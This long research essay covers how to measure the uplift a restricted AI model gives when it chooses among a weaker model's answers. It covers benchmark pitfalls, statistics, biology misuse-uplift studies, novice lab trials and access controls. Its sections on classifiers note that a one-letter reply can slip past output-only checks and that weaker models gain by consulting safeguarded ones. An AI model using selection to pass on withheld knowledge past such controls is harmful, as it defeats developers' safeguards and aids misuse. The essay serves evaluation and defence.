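Researchers often compare selectors on multiple-choice exams such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA, because a program can mark them. These exams are a poor test of selection. On a four-option question, eight random letters include the correct one 90% of the time, so the list of candidates is nearly the same as the question's own list of options, and choosing from it amounts to answering the question directly.

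Suppose the weaker model cannot solve any of the questions and picks letters at random, while the restricted model answers 80% of them correctly by itself. The weaker model alone scores 25%. With the restricted model as selector, the score is at least 72%, and the weaker model has contributed nothing to this uplift of at least 47 points. If the questions had no answer options, the weaker model would almost never write a correct answer, and the uplift would be close to zero.

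*INFUSER* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, leaves multiple-choice tests out of its coverage results for this reason. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) gives the same warning about mathematics problems with few plausible answers, where enough tries will also raise coverage by luck.

The options give away information too. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, against 10% for guessing, and 39% on MMLU, against 25%. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a model tried about 12,000 four-option legal questions eight times each, again seeing only the options. It was right all eight times on 1,419 of them, while random guessing would be expected to do that on fewer than one.

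Open-ended questions are the better solution, but for evaluators who have only multiple-choice questions, *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) suggests pooling the options of several questions, so that a model looks for five answers in one list of 20. This removes the advantage of ruling out a question's other three options without penalising a model that recognises the right answer. Pooling helps less with selection, because eight random picks from 20 options still include the right one 34% of the time.

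### Five models choosing among answers about videos

*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tries to separate choosing from solving, using multiple-choice questions about videos. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, watched frames from each video and wrote eight answers with its reasoning. A selector then watched the video for itself and chose an answer.

The study adds two controls. The selector replies with an option letter, so it can name an option that none of the eight candidates chose. The usual scoring counts that as a success if the letter is right, but the first control, candidates-only scoring, counts it as wrong. The second control, the Selection Increment, is the selector's accuracy with the candidates minus the same model's accuracy when it answers without seeing them.

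The main test was Video-Holmes, a set of 1,837 questions with six options each. A single answer from Qwen3.5-27B was right 55.6% of the time, and a majority vote of eight answers was right 58.9% of the time. Coverage, the share of questions where at least one of the eight answers was right, was 78.8%. Eight random guesses would include the right option about 77% of the time, so coverage shows very little about what the model had worked out.

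| Selector | Answering alone | Choosing | Selection Increment | Compared with the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27.7% | 56.4% | +28.7 | −2.5 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 32.5% | 51.8% | +19.3 | −7.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 39.7% | 57.3% | +17.6 | −1.6 |
| InternVL3-38B | 47.7% | 58.6% | +10.9 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 62.0% | +7.9 | +3.1 |

The models that were worst at answering gained the most from the candidates, because they had the most room to improve. None of the four open models beat a simple vote, so a model can have a large Selection Increment without being a good selector.

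The first row exaggerates the pattern because a limit on reply length cut off much of Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning when it answered alone. As a result, it scored 27.7% on questions it had got right 55.6% of the time as the writer. With a longer limit, its increment shrank and its choices tied with the vote.

GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over the vote is also uncertain. Candidates-only scoring reduced it from 3.1 points to 1.8, and the study did not establish the smaller lead. The leak was larger on TempCompass, another set of video questions, where Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 87.2% as selector against 79.2% for the vote. Nearly half of that 8-point lead came from options that no candidate had chosen. Muse scored 88.3% without seeing any candidates, so anyone with access to it would have scored higher by asking it directly.

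On VRBench, where the vote was already right 91% of the time, Muse lowered the score by 3.3 points and GPT-5.6 Sol lowered it by 1.6. They overruled correct majorities more often than they corrected wrong ones. A test of easy questions could therefore make even a very capable selector seem useless.

Phi-3.5-Vision, the weakest selector compared with the vote, also favored the first option. On EgoSchema, which has five options per question, it chose the first option up to 8 percentage points more often than that option was right, while the stronger models stayed within 1.4 points. Phi did this only when it replied with a bare letter instead of "Answer: A". On one test set, its bare-letter replies named the first option 28 to 32 points too often. The study did not control which form Phi used, so a bare letter may be a sign of poor judgement rather than its cause. Even so, evaluators should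 let a selector reason before it replies and then pass on only the label.

The sizes of these gains probably don't carry over to factual questions. A selector that receives the video can use it as evidence, but a selector judging ferry dates usually has only what it learned in training. The two controls work for both kinds of question.

### Review, selection and the stronger model alone

Zhang and Shrestha found that the choice of comparison can also make review look far better than it is. When Qwen3-8B reviewed mathematics answers by Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose by 33.2 points, but it was still 6.4 points lower than when Qwen3-8B worked alone. They call this kind of gain capability transfer, because the reviewer supplies answers it could have given alone.

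The 48 writer-reviewer pairs came from 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, tested on mathematics, general knowledge, programming and reasoning. On average, a stronger reviewer raised the weaker writer's score by 7.6 points. Questions that the reviewer had solved when working alone, but the writer had not, contributed 8.4 points to that average, and all the other questions reduced it by almost one point.

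The table compares each way of using two models with the stronger model alone. Cost here means the computing power used.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model reviews the weaker | −3.0 points | 2.8 times |
| Weaker model reviews the stronger | −1.6 points | 2.6 times |
| Trained classifier picks one of two separate answers | +1.2 points | 1.9 times |
| AI judge picks one of two separate answers | +4.1 points | 1.9 times, plus a fee |
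| Perfect choice between the two answers | +7.6 points | |

The classifier used measurements such as the length of each answer and the probability that the model that wrote it had given to each word, but not what the answers meant. Zhang and Shrestha trained it for each pair on questions with known answers. An untrained rule, which took the answer whose model had given its words the higher average probability, scored 3.7 points below the stronger model alone. The AI judge, a commercial model called JEV, read the question and both answers.

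These results don't measure how much a restricted model could add by choosing among a weaker model's answers, because one of the two answers was always the stronger model's own.

Reviewers tend to follow the answer they have read, which is another reason to test the restricted model's own knowledge in a separate run. On mathematics questions, reviewers who read the other model's solution kept 65% of the correct answers that only they had found. When they saw their own earlier solutions instead, they kept 99.8%, so the second look alone did not cause the losses. Asking reviewers to commit to an answer before considering the other model's solution didn't help, because that solution was already in the prompt.

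Eight wrong candidates could mislead a selector in the same way. The risk may be smaller for models that reason at length. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-8B kept 93% of such answers when it reviewed the weaker Llama model, up from 77%.

### When solving is the thing to measure

For a customer who can use both models, a measure of uplift is flawed if it counts solving. If the second model improves results only by answering the questions itself, the customer should ask it directly instead of having it choose among candidates. The Selection Increment is meant for deciding between these two uses.

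Someone who can't get answers directly from the restricted model still receives knowledge the developer meant to withhold if the model works out that the ferry first crossed in 1894 and replies "B". In that case, subtracting the model's own ability from the measured uplift would remove what an access rule is supposed to control.

In the earlier example of 100 questions, the weaker model scored 23% alone, the restricted model 80% alone, and the restricted selector about 46%. The Selection Increment is then −34 points, while the selection uplift is +23. Both describe the same result against a different alternative, and they always differ by the gap between the two models:

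selection uplift − Selection Increment = restricted model alone − weaker model alone

Here, 23 − (−34) = 57. A developer who looked only at the Selection Increment would think the selector was worthless, even though it doubled the weaker model's score.

An evaluation is flawed if it gives credit for answers the weaker model never wrote. Evaluators can prevent this by numbering the candidates and accepting only a number in reply. They also have to measure marginal uplift, which subtracts what a public selector would have achieved. The public selector may also solve some of the questions, so this comparison treats both selectors alike.

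It is still worth finding out how the restricted model makes its choices. Evaluators can ask it each question several times without showing it the candidate answers, then split the uplift results by how often it was right. If the marginal uplift comes mostly from questions the restricted model can answer, its labels are passing on knowledge that ordinary tests would already have found. If much of it comes from questions the model usually gets wrong, the model is recognising answers it can't reliably produce, and a developer who tests only its own answers will underestimate how much it can improve a weaker model.

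### Eight conditions on the same questions

A fair evaluation could use harmless questions whose answers can be checked in a reliable document, such as who cast a church bell or when a ferry line opened. Some should come from specialised subjects, where the restricted model is most likely to know more than public models. The questions should be hard enough that a majority vote often fails, but not so hard that the weaker model never writes the right answer.

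The best public model writes eight candidates for each question, and every selector gets the same eight.

| Condition | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Single answer | Starting point for selection uplift |
| Random pick | Should match the single answer on average, which checks the set-up |
| Majority vote | Gain from counting, without a judge |
| Self-selection | Gain from the writer's second look |
| Best public selector | Baseline for marginal uplift |
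| Restricted selector | The result of interest |
| Oracle selection | Ceiling for every selector |
| Restricted model alone | What it can answer without candidates |

The test should include both majority vote and self-selection, because either can be the stronger baseline. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared them on the same eight answers to each problem in two mathematics test sets. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the vote beat self-selection by 8.0 and 11.3 points. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it led by only 2.0 and 1.3 points, differences that could be due to chance. But in the earlier software experiments, an AI judge usually beat picking the answer most like the others.

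Evaluators should use a separate set of questions to choose the best public selector. If they try ten selectors on the test itself and keep the top scorer, luck will inflate its score and the marginal uplift will look too small. The candidates should include panels of judges and models that can search the web, since anyone can use those too.

Giving every selector the same candidates isolates the selector's contribution, but it doesn't equalise computation, because a restricted selector may write thousands of words of private reasoning for each choice. A second comparison should let the public method use as much computation, for example on more candidates or more judges. Mirzaei counted every token that each method generated and compared the method with a majority vote that used the same number of tokens. In 36 such comparisons, covering methods such as self-criticism and debate between copies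 of a model, no method was reliably better than the vote.

Evaluators can reuse the same candidates to test different budgets. Mirzaei had each model write 16 answers per question, then drew smaller sets from them at random, 200 times for each size. This gave the vote's accuracy at every budget up to 16 answers.

### Details that can change the result

Evaluators should randomise the order of the candidates each time they repeat the test. A selector that favours the first position will then make more mistakes, but it won't systematically favour one kind of answer. Evaluators also have to decide whether to show repeated answers. On TempCompass, Qwen3.5-27B chose the most common answer 95% of the time, which it could have done by counting. Removing repeats would prevent this but would also hide useful evidence, so using the same rule for every selector matters more than which rule is used.

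Each selector should choose twice, once with a "none of these" option and once without. The forced choice gives the accuracy used for uplift, and the choice with the option shows how many wrong answers the selector would have withheld. Evaluators should record how often each selector uses the option, because a selector could ignore it unnoticed. Something similar happened when Mirzaei tested Reflexion, a method in which a model revises its answer only if it judges the answer wrong. The smallest model judged every answer correct and never revised any, but the method still scored well because it had become so cheap to run.

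Free-text answers need a grader that can tell that "1894" and "the spring of '94" mean the same year. Chandak and colleagues compared ways of marking answers to hard mathematics problems, using a scale on which 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the true result:

| Marking method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Model with 1.7 billion parameters, given the correct answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters), given the correct answer | 0.98 |
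| DeepSeek-V3, not given it | 0.72 |
| Multiple-choice version of the same problems | 0.26 |

A small grader with the answer key is better than a huge one without it. The restricted model should not be the grader, because it would tend to approve its own choices. The simplest way to keep grading blind is to grade all the candidate answers before any selector sees them, so the grader can't know which ones will be chosen.

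Evaluators should record refusals separately. A restricted model may decline to choose, or the service may pass the question to a less capable model, so evaluators also need to log which model replied. They can then score refusals both as wrong answers and by substituting the public selector's choice, which a determined user would fall back on.

Leaving out even a few unusable replies can change whether a result is statistically significant. GPT-5.6 Sol returned no usable choice for three of the 1,837 Video-Holmes questions. Under candidates-only scoring, when *Selecting or Solving?* left these out, the chance of seeing a lead at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference was 4.3%. Counting the three as wrong raised that chance to 5.9%, above the usual 5% threshold for significance.

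### How many questions does it take?

Two selectors that choose from the same candidates will agree on most questions. Only the questions on which exactly one of them is right affect the difference in their scores. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for how many questions such a comparison needs. If u is the marginal uplift and d is the share of questions on which exactly one selector is right, the formula becomes:

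questions needed = 7.85 × (d − u²) ÷ u²

The constant 7.85 follows from the conventional choice of a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a true uplift of u (80% power).

In the 100-question example, the marginal uplift was about 8.5 points. Suppose only the restricted selector is right on 15% of questions and only the public selector on 6.5%. The outcome then differs on 21.5% of questions, and the calculation is:

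7.85 × (0.215 − 0.085²) ÷ 0.085² ≈ 226

A slightly more cautious version of the formula gives 231, so about 230 questions are enough. On average, only the restricted selector would be right on about 35 of them, and only the public selector on about 15.

Pairing the results question by question greatly reduces the number of questions needed. If evaluators compared only the two overall scores, 45.5% and 37%, as if each selector had faced different questions, they would need about 520 questions per selector. Kotawala found a similar reduction on 40 comparisons from a public ranking of models, where the unpaired formula typically gave a number 2.15 times as large as the paired one. Some standard calculators can lead evaluators to use too few questions. Three of the five methods Kotawala checked gave half the right number when a user applied a common correction for pairing to their output.

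Smaller uplifts need far larger tests:

| Marginal uplift | Questions on which one selector is right | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 points | 21.5% | 226 |
| 8.5 points | 35% | 373 |
| 3 points | 21.5% | 1,868 |
| 1.8 points | 10% | 2,415 |

The last row uses the uplift from the earlier example of widely published facts. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, which is too few even for the first row.

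Detecting an uplift is also easier than measuring it precisely. If 230 questions show an uplift of 8.5 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.6 to 14.4 points. Narrowing the interval to 3 points either side of the estimate takes nearly 900 questions. If the 230-question test found no difference, with the selectors still disagreeing on 21.5% of questions, the true uplift could be as high as 6 points. A developer who wants to show that a selector is harmless to release therefore needs a larger test than someone who only wants to show that it adds something.

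These numbers hold only if the questions are unrelated. Ten questions about the same ferry company provide less information than ten about different companies, because a model that has learned the company's history may get them all right. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that ignoring such groups can make a score look three times as precise as it is. If grouping makes the true margin of error 1.5 times as large, about 510 questions are needed instead of 226.

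Repeating the test on the same questions reduces the variance of the result, but only up to a point. Evaluators can generate new candidates, shuffle them again and average the results for each question, though the repeats don't count as extra questions. In Miller's example for a single model's score, where difficulty is spread evenly, averaging two answers per question cuts the variance by a third, averaging four cuts it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

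Evaluators can make fewer calls to the restricted model, because the forced choice can change the score only when the list contains both right and wrong candidates. In the 100-question example, about 57% of lists contain a correct candidate, so the restricted selector has to judge only about 130 of the 230 lists. The other 100 lists still count in the total, and evaluators need them to test the "none of these" option.

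### Why gap recovered becomes unstable

The gap between the two models is the denominator of gap recovered, so when that gap is small, a slight error in measuring it greatly changes the result.

Suppose the weaker model scores 60%, the restricted model scores 63%, and selection adds 2 points, so it recovers 67% of the gap. A test of 230 questions might measure the gap between the models to within 6 points, so the true gap could be from −3 to 9 points. With the same 2-point uplift, the gap recovered would be 22% if the true gap were 9 points, 200% if it were 1 point and 2,000% if it were a tenth of a point. If the restricted model were slightly worse than the weaker one, the percentage would be negative. The same 6-point error has little effect in the 100-question example, where the gap is 57 points and the percentage stays between about 36% and 44%.

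*Ratios* (Franz, 2007) explains that if the data can't rule out a denominator of zero, a valid confidence interval for the ratio is unbounded, and any method that always gives finite limits can be badly wrong. Reporting the ratio only when its interval turns out to be finite also makes the stated confidence level misleading. Evaluators should therefore decide before the test whether to report gap recovered, and report it only for models that earlier results show to be far apart.

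Averaging the ratio over several subjects can be even more misleading. If selection adds 10 points in a subject where the gap is 40 and 2 points in one where the gap is 1, the ratios are 25% and 200%, which average 112%. Averaging the scores before calculating the ratio gives 6 ÷ 20.5, or 29%. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) also averages first for a similar measure, because individual values can become arbitrarily large.

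The complete recovery that Zhou and colleagues reported for GPT-4o and Qwen3-4B has this weakness, because the gap between the two models was only two or three problems.

A fair test uses the best public model as the writer, and on many subjects that model may score close to the restricted one. A small gap doesn't distort marginal uplift in points, because that measure doesn't divide by the gap.

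## When does a higher score mean a greater capacity for harm?

A test on harmless questions can show that a restricted selector gives people more correct answers. Whether those answers let anyone do more damage depends on what they could already do and what else the task requires. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) gives an example similar to selection. A model may be good at finding errors that examiners have added to published laboratory protocols, but this isn't direct evidence that it can help someone work out why a real experiment failed.

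*Misuse uplift* is the number of harmful tasks a person can complete with a restricted capability but could not complete with public tools alone. Marginal uplift also compares the restricted model with public ones, but it counts correct answers.

### When refusals look like missing knowledge

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, turn this idea into a number:

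misuse uplift = share of harmful tasks completed with a strong model's help − share a weak model completes alone

Existing questions were unsuitable for measuring it. Two safeguarded Claude models answered more than 99.9% of the questions in a leading earlier set, so that set couldn't show what safeguards prevent. Brown and colleagues generated thousands of new questions and kept about 1% of them, including 50 multiple-choice questions in biology. Each had to meet three conditions:

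- Weak models usually get it wrong.
- Strong models with safeguards refuse to answer it.
- Strong models that are willing to answer get it right.

Brown and colleagues counted an answer as correct if three capable models agreed on it, rather than using an answer key written by experts. Anyone can download two of those models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3. A large gain over a small model such as Qwen2.5-7B is poor evidence of a gain over the best public tools, because two of those tools had already chosen every answer that counted as correct.

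Brown and colleagues also measured the gain for much larger downloadable models, with these results on the biology questions:

| Downloadable model | Alone | With GPT-5's help | With Gemini 2.5's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 73% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 78% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 34% | 71% | 81% |

Llama gained the most, 37 points with GPT-5 and 47 with Gemini, but it still had the lowest score in every column. Brown and colleagues attribute its low score without help partly to refusals. If Llama would have scored 70% by answering every question, about the same as the two Qwen models, then 36 points of each gain would have come from questions it could have answered but refused. Help from GPT-5 would have added one point of knowledge, and help from Gemini 11.

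A refusal is an obstacle for someone who has only that model, but anyone can switch to Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 68% on the same questions without help. The baseline for misuse uplift should therefore be the best public tool, rather than whichever one the evaluators picked.

Refusals could distort a test of selectors in the same way. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the restricted selector scored about 45.5% and the public one 37%. If the public selector refused to judge half of the lists and evaluators counted the refusals as wrong, it would score about 18.5%. The apparent marginal uplift would rise from 8.5 points to 27, although neither selector's ability had changed. Harmless questions largely avoid this problem. Brown and colleagues were also testing safeguards, so they needed harmful questions, which they release only under controlled access.

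Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, and Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Divide, Consult, Conquer*, also found that weaker models did better on harmful tasks when they could consult safeguarded stronger ones. In both studies, however, the stronger models gave full answers, which can convey much more information than a choice among the weaker model's answers.

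### Novices choosing for themselves

Those results are all about models, but a person who gets different answers to the same question from several public models has to choose among them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard that can be. In the study, 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments worked on difficult computer-based problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Some participants could use several leading models of 2025, and others had only the internet.

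Access to the models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy was about three and a half times as high. Novices with the models beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI.

Models working alone often scored higher than novices using models. On a molecular biology test, novices using models scored 25%, while a model alone scored 49%. The clearest exception was HLE, the set of very hard expert questions, where novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. That result is less reliable because a few participants had found some of the HLE questions posted online.

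Poor judgement of the models' answers probably explains part of the gap. Most participants with models tried to check the answers they got, but about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. They were also overconfident, as they were right only about 45% of the time when they reported complete certainty.

A good selector would help these people more than it would help an expert, who can already reject many bad answers. The selector wouldn't have to be a restricted model. On the molecular biology test, a novice could have nearly doubled the typical score by copying a public model's answers.

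### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Answering questions at a computer is still far from producing anything. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial of whether AI helps novices do practical laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience attempted five hands-on tasks that modelled a workflow with both legitimate and harmful uses. They had 39 four-hour sessions and no technical instruction from staff.

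Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that block some biology requests, which reduced refusals. The people assessing the results did not know each participant's group.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, so the trial gave no evidence that AI helped people complete the whole sequence. But so few people finished in either group that the trial can't rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

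Other measures favoured the AI group slightly. Its success rate was higher on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. After the trial, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that combined all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

Most of the specialists and experienced forecasters who predicted the outcome expected a larger effect, according to an essay by one of the trial's authors for the evaluation organisation METR (2026). Some lowered their risk estimates after seeing the result. The essay also warns that such trials may understate what AI can do in practice. Participants may be slow to learn how to use the models, and other developers can take months to build tools that make a new model more useful.

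This trial compared AI with no AI, so it doesn't show how a restricted model compares with the best public ones. The participants also received full answers, explanations and follow-up advice, while a selector gives only the letter of the answer it chooses. A selector built from the same 2025 models would probably have helped them less.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

Hong and colleagues' figures for one of the tasks suggested that practical skill was the main obstacle. In the AI group, 60 people requested materials for it and 56 of them requested the right ones, but only 12 completed the task.

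Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reached a different view after reading the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND carried out the analysis jointly. Many participants had requested several alternative materials, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. Only 33 used the right materials in their final attempt, and four of those used an unsuitable method, leaving 29 with a workable plan.

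This is close to a selection problem. Of the 60 people, 93% included the right materials in their requests, which resembles coverage, but only 59% of that group then used them, which resembles selection accuracy. The comparison isn't exact, because someone who requests everything available will always include the right materials, just as random guesses inflate coverage on a multiple-choice exam.

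The reanalysis also changes the estimate of how hard the practical work was. Twelve of the 56 people succeeded, or 21%, but all twelve were among the 29 with a workable plan, which makes the success rate in that group 41%. If a perfect selector had given all 56 a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 23 people would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is generous, because the people who chose well may also have been better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that the people without a workable plan might have failed even with one. Seventeen of the 29 people who had a workable plan still failed, so better advice would have removed only one of the obstacles.

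Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the most consequential mistakes. The older models were also much worse at handling poorly written requests, which matters for novices. A new trial could therefore find a larger benefit from AI.

Better public models may bring more tasks within a novice's reach, which would raise the overall danger. But if a public model gives the right advice the first time, a restricted model can't improve on it by choosing among its answers, so withholding the restricted model prevents less harm.

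### How gains multiply over many steps

Suppose a task has n steps, each step needs one correct answer, and a person gets each answer right with probability p. If the steps are independent and a single mistake is fatal, then:

chance of completing the task = pⁿ

In this invented example, the weaker model's first answer is right 80% of the time. A public selector raises accuracy to 88%, and a restricted selector raises it to 90%.

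| Steps | First answer | Public selector | Restricted selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 88% | 90% |
| 10 | 11% | 28% | 35% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 2.2% | 4.2% |

A 10-point gain on single questions more than triples the chance of completing ten steps and multiplies the chance of completing 30 by about 34. The restricted selector's relative advantage over the public one also grows with the number of steps, and at 30 steps the chance of success is nearly twice as high with the restricted selector. In percentage points, its lead rises from 2 on single questions to 7 at ten steps, then falls back to 2 at 30 steps because hardly anyone completes a task that long with either selector.

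Success also depends on practical skill. If the person carries out each step properly only 70% of the time, even perfect advice gives a 2.8% chance of completing ten steps. The chance is 0.8% with the public selector and 1.0% with the restricted one. Practical skill is the main limit here, and improving it would help far more than improving the advice. But the restricted selector still makes success 25% more likely than the public one does. If 1,000 people each tried once, about ten would succeed instead of eight, which could matter greatly if each success were catastrophic.

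Gains stop multiplying when people can notice a failure and try again. With three independent tries at each of the ten steps and no limit on skill, people using the weaker model's first answers would succeed 92% of the time. The restricted selector would raise that to 99.0% and the public one to 98.3%, so the restricted selector's lead would shrink from 7 percentage points to less than one. Retrying helps less if the model repeats the same bad advice, as models often do.

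Gains also don't multiply across steps when the steps succeed or fail together. If the same misunderstanding ruins either every step or none, a ten-step task is no harder than a single step, and the restricted selector scores 2 points higher than the public one however long the task is.

The laboratory trial shows that a lead at individual steps may mean little. Hong and colleagues monitored 22 steps across four tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group at 21 of them. The steps came in sequence, and a group that starts more quickly tends to stay ahead at later steps, so these were not 21 separate successes. If a 1.4-fold advantage on each task had multiplied across the three core tasks, the AI group would have been nearly three times as likely to complete them all, but its actual completion rate was slightly lower than the internet group's. Only nine people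 in total completed all three, so chance could explain much of the shortfall. Another possible explanation is that the same few capable people succeeded at everything, with or without AI.

Choosing better answers to a single hard step, however, can make a whole task much more likely to succeed while barely changing an average score over many questions. Suppose nine steps each succeed 90% of the time, and the weaker model gets the tenth right only once in a hundred tries. The chance of completing all ten is 0.4%. A perfect selector choosing among eight answers to the tenth step would raise that step's success rate to 7.7% and the whole task's to 3%. If only the restricted model could recognise the right answer, nearly all of this increase would be misuse uplift.

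### Is judgement or practical skill the harder barrier?

Physical skill may be a temporary obstacle. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that biosecurity specialists rely too much on novices' inexperience. They estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques within days under supervision and within weeks without it, but learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. If they are right, a persistent novice would eventually be limited less by practical skill than by judgement, which a selector supplies.

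The trial's results only partly fit that argument. Participants had eight weeks of practice, but most of those with a workable plan for the task that Rodriguez and colleagues studied still failed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a technique that is hard to describe in text. A selector can't demonstrate a technique either, because it returns only a letter.

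Whether a higher score means a greater capacity for harm also depends on what the novice reports. To choose among four explanations of a failed experiment, the selector needs an accurate account of what happened, and a novice may not know which details matter. Photographs might help, but 40% of the AI group never gave the models an image to analyse.

The selector needs expert judgement too, and current models have only some of it. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 points in real drug discovery and genomics projects and asked them to decide what to do next. The scoring criteria came from what the laboratory had decided. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41% of the criteria. A laboratory's decision isn't always the best one, so some choices that missed the criteria may have been reasonable.

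The models interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they had much of the knowledge needed for the right decision. A selector's choice could work like such a hint by pointing a public model to an option it had listed but not preferred. But the selector must know which option is right, and a restricted model that shares the public models' weakness at planning experiments would often choose the wrong one.

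A trial could test this by giving three groups of novices a harmless laboratory task. All three groups would have public models, but the second would also have a public selector and the third a restricted selector. The trial would have to be much larger than the 2025 trial. If the true completion rate is 6.6% in one group and twice that in another, each group needs about 320 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A task that more novices can complete would need fewer people. Recording which advice each person followed would show whether failures came from bad choices or bad technique.

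## Which access controls limit selection, and what do they cost?

A selector can reply with a single letter, so a control that checks the request, which includes the question and candidate answers, has much more information to use than one that checks only the reply.

| Control | What it inspects | Effect on a request to choose | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The request, as the model reads it | The model can decline to choose | Refusals of legitimate questions |
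| Check on outputs alone | The reply | Very little, since the reply is a letter | Computing power |
| Check on inputs or the whole exchange | The question and all candidates | Blocks it or sends it to a weaker model | False alarms and computing power |
| Verified-user tiers | Who is asking | Decides who can use the selector at all | Privacy and unequal access |
| Account monitoring | Patterns across many requests | Can reveal repeated choosing in a closed subject | Late action and mistaken suspicion |
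| Removing the knowledge | Nothing, because it changes the model | Leaves the selector to judge by plausibility | Possible loss of related knowledge |

### What each control can see

A model with refusal training reads the question and all the candidate answers before it replies, so it can refuse to choose just as it can refuse to answer. But it sees only the text, and Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues that the right response to many biology questions depends on who is asking and why, which a model can't verify. Developers also need to test separately whether a model refuses to choose, because one that refuses to write an answer may still pick one.

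A classifier that checks only outputs receives the same letter "B" whether the question is about a ferry or a pathogen. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers had a broader version of this problem because they checked inputs and outputs separately. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that some replies looked harmless alone but harmful when read with the request. A newer classifier judges the request and reply together, which cut testers' successful attempts to defeat the safeguards by more than half.

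When the model selects an answer by replying with only a letter, a classifier that reads both the prompt and the reply can treat "B" as if the model had written answer B in full. The classifier still has to judge that answer by its subject. A check only for dangerous details that the user didn't already have would find none, because the user supplied every candidate.

Anthropic's first classifiers increased compute use by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. Judging whole exchanges added another 50% to compute use, so Anthropic introduced a lightweight first check that passes only suspicious exchanges to the stronger classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that this new system uses one-fortieth of the compute of the basic exchange classifier. It now adds about 1% to compute use and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries. The first check reads the model's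 internal activity rather than its words, so it might detect a model working out a dangerous answer even when the reply is one letter. Anthropic's published tests cover attempts to extract harmful information, but not requests to choose among another model's answers.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the checks on Opus 5 and 5.5 review everything the model reads, including files and search results. The checks therefore cover candidate answers in an attached file as well as those in the message.

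*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on requests to judge. One version of the test used 61 routine tasks adapted from published biology research and asked models only whether to accept or refuse each one, replying with a verdict and a few fixed labels. In one set-up with GPT-5.5, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the tasks before the model could judge them, the same share as when GPT-5.5 had to do the tasks itself. Asking for a verdict differs from asking for the best answer, but the result suggests that a short reply does not exempt a request from these filters.

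Anthropic sends Fable 5's flagged biology questions to Opus 5, so a person whose request is blocked may still get a choice, but from a selector that anyone can use. In the earlier example of 100 questions, switching selectors would lower the score from about 46% to 37%, so the person would lose only the marginal uplift.

Verified-user tiers apply whether the model returns a single letter or a long report, because users have to qualify before they send any request. Account monitoring relies on patterns across requests. One request to choose among four explanations looks like part of a teacher's marking, but several thousand in one restricted subject might not.

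However, patterns of use don't show a user's motives. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that Anthropic cut off several users whose activity resembled weapons research, without knowing what they intended. TechSpot's *Anthropic says it blocked state-sponsored attempts to use Claude for bioweapons research* (2026) reports that Anthropic described at least five cases.

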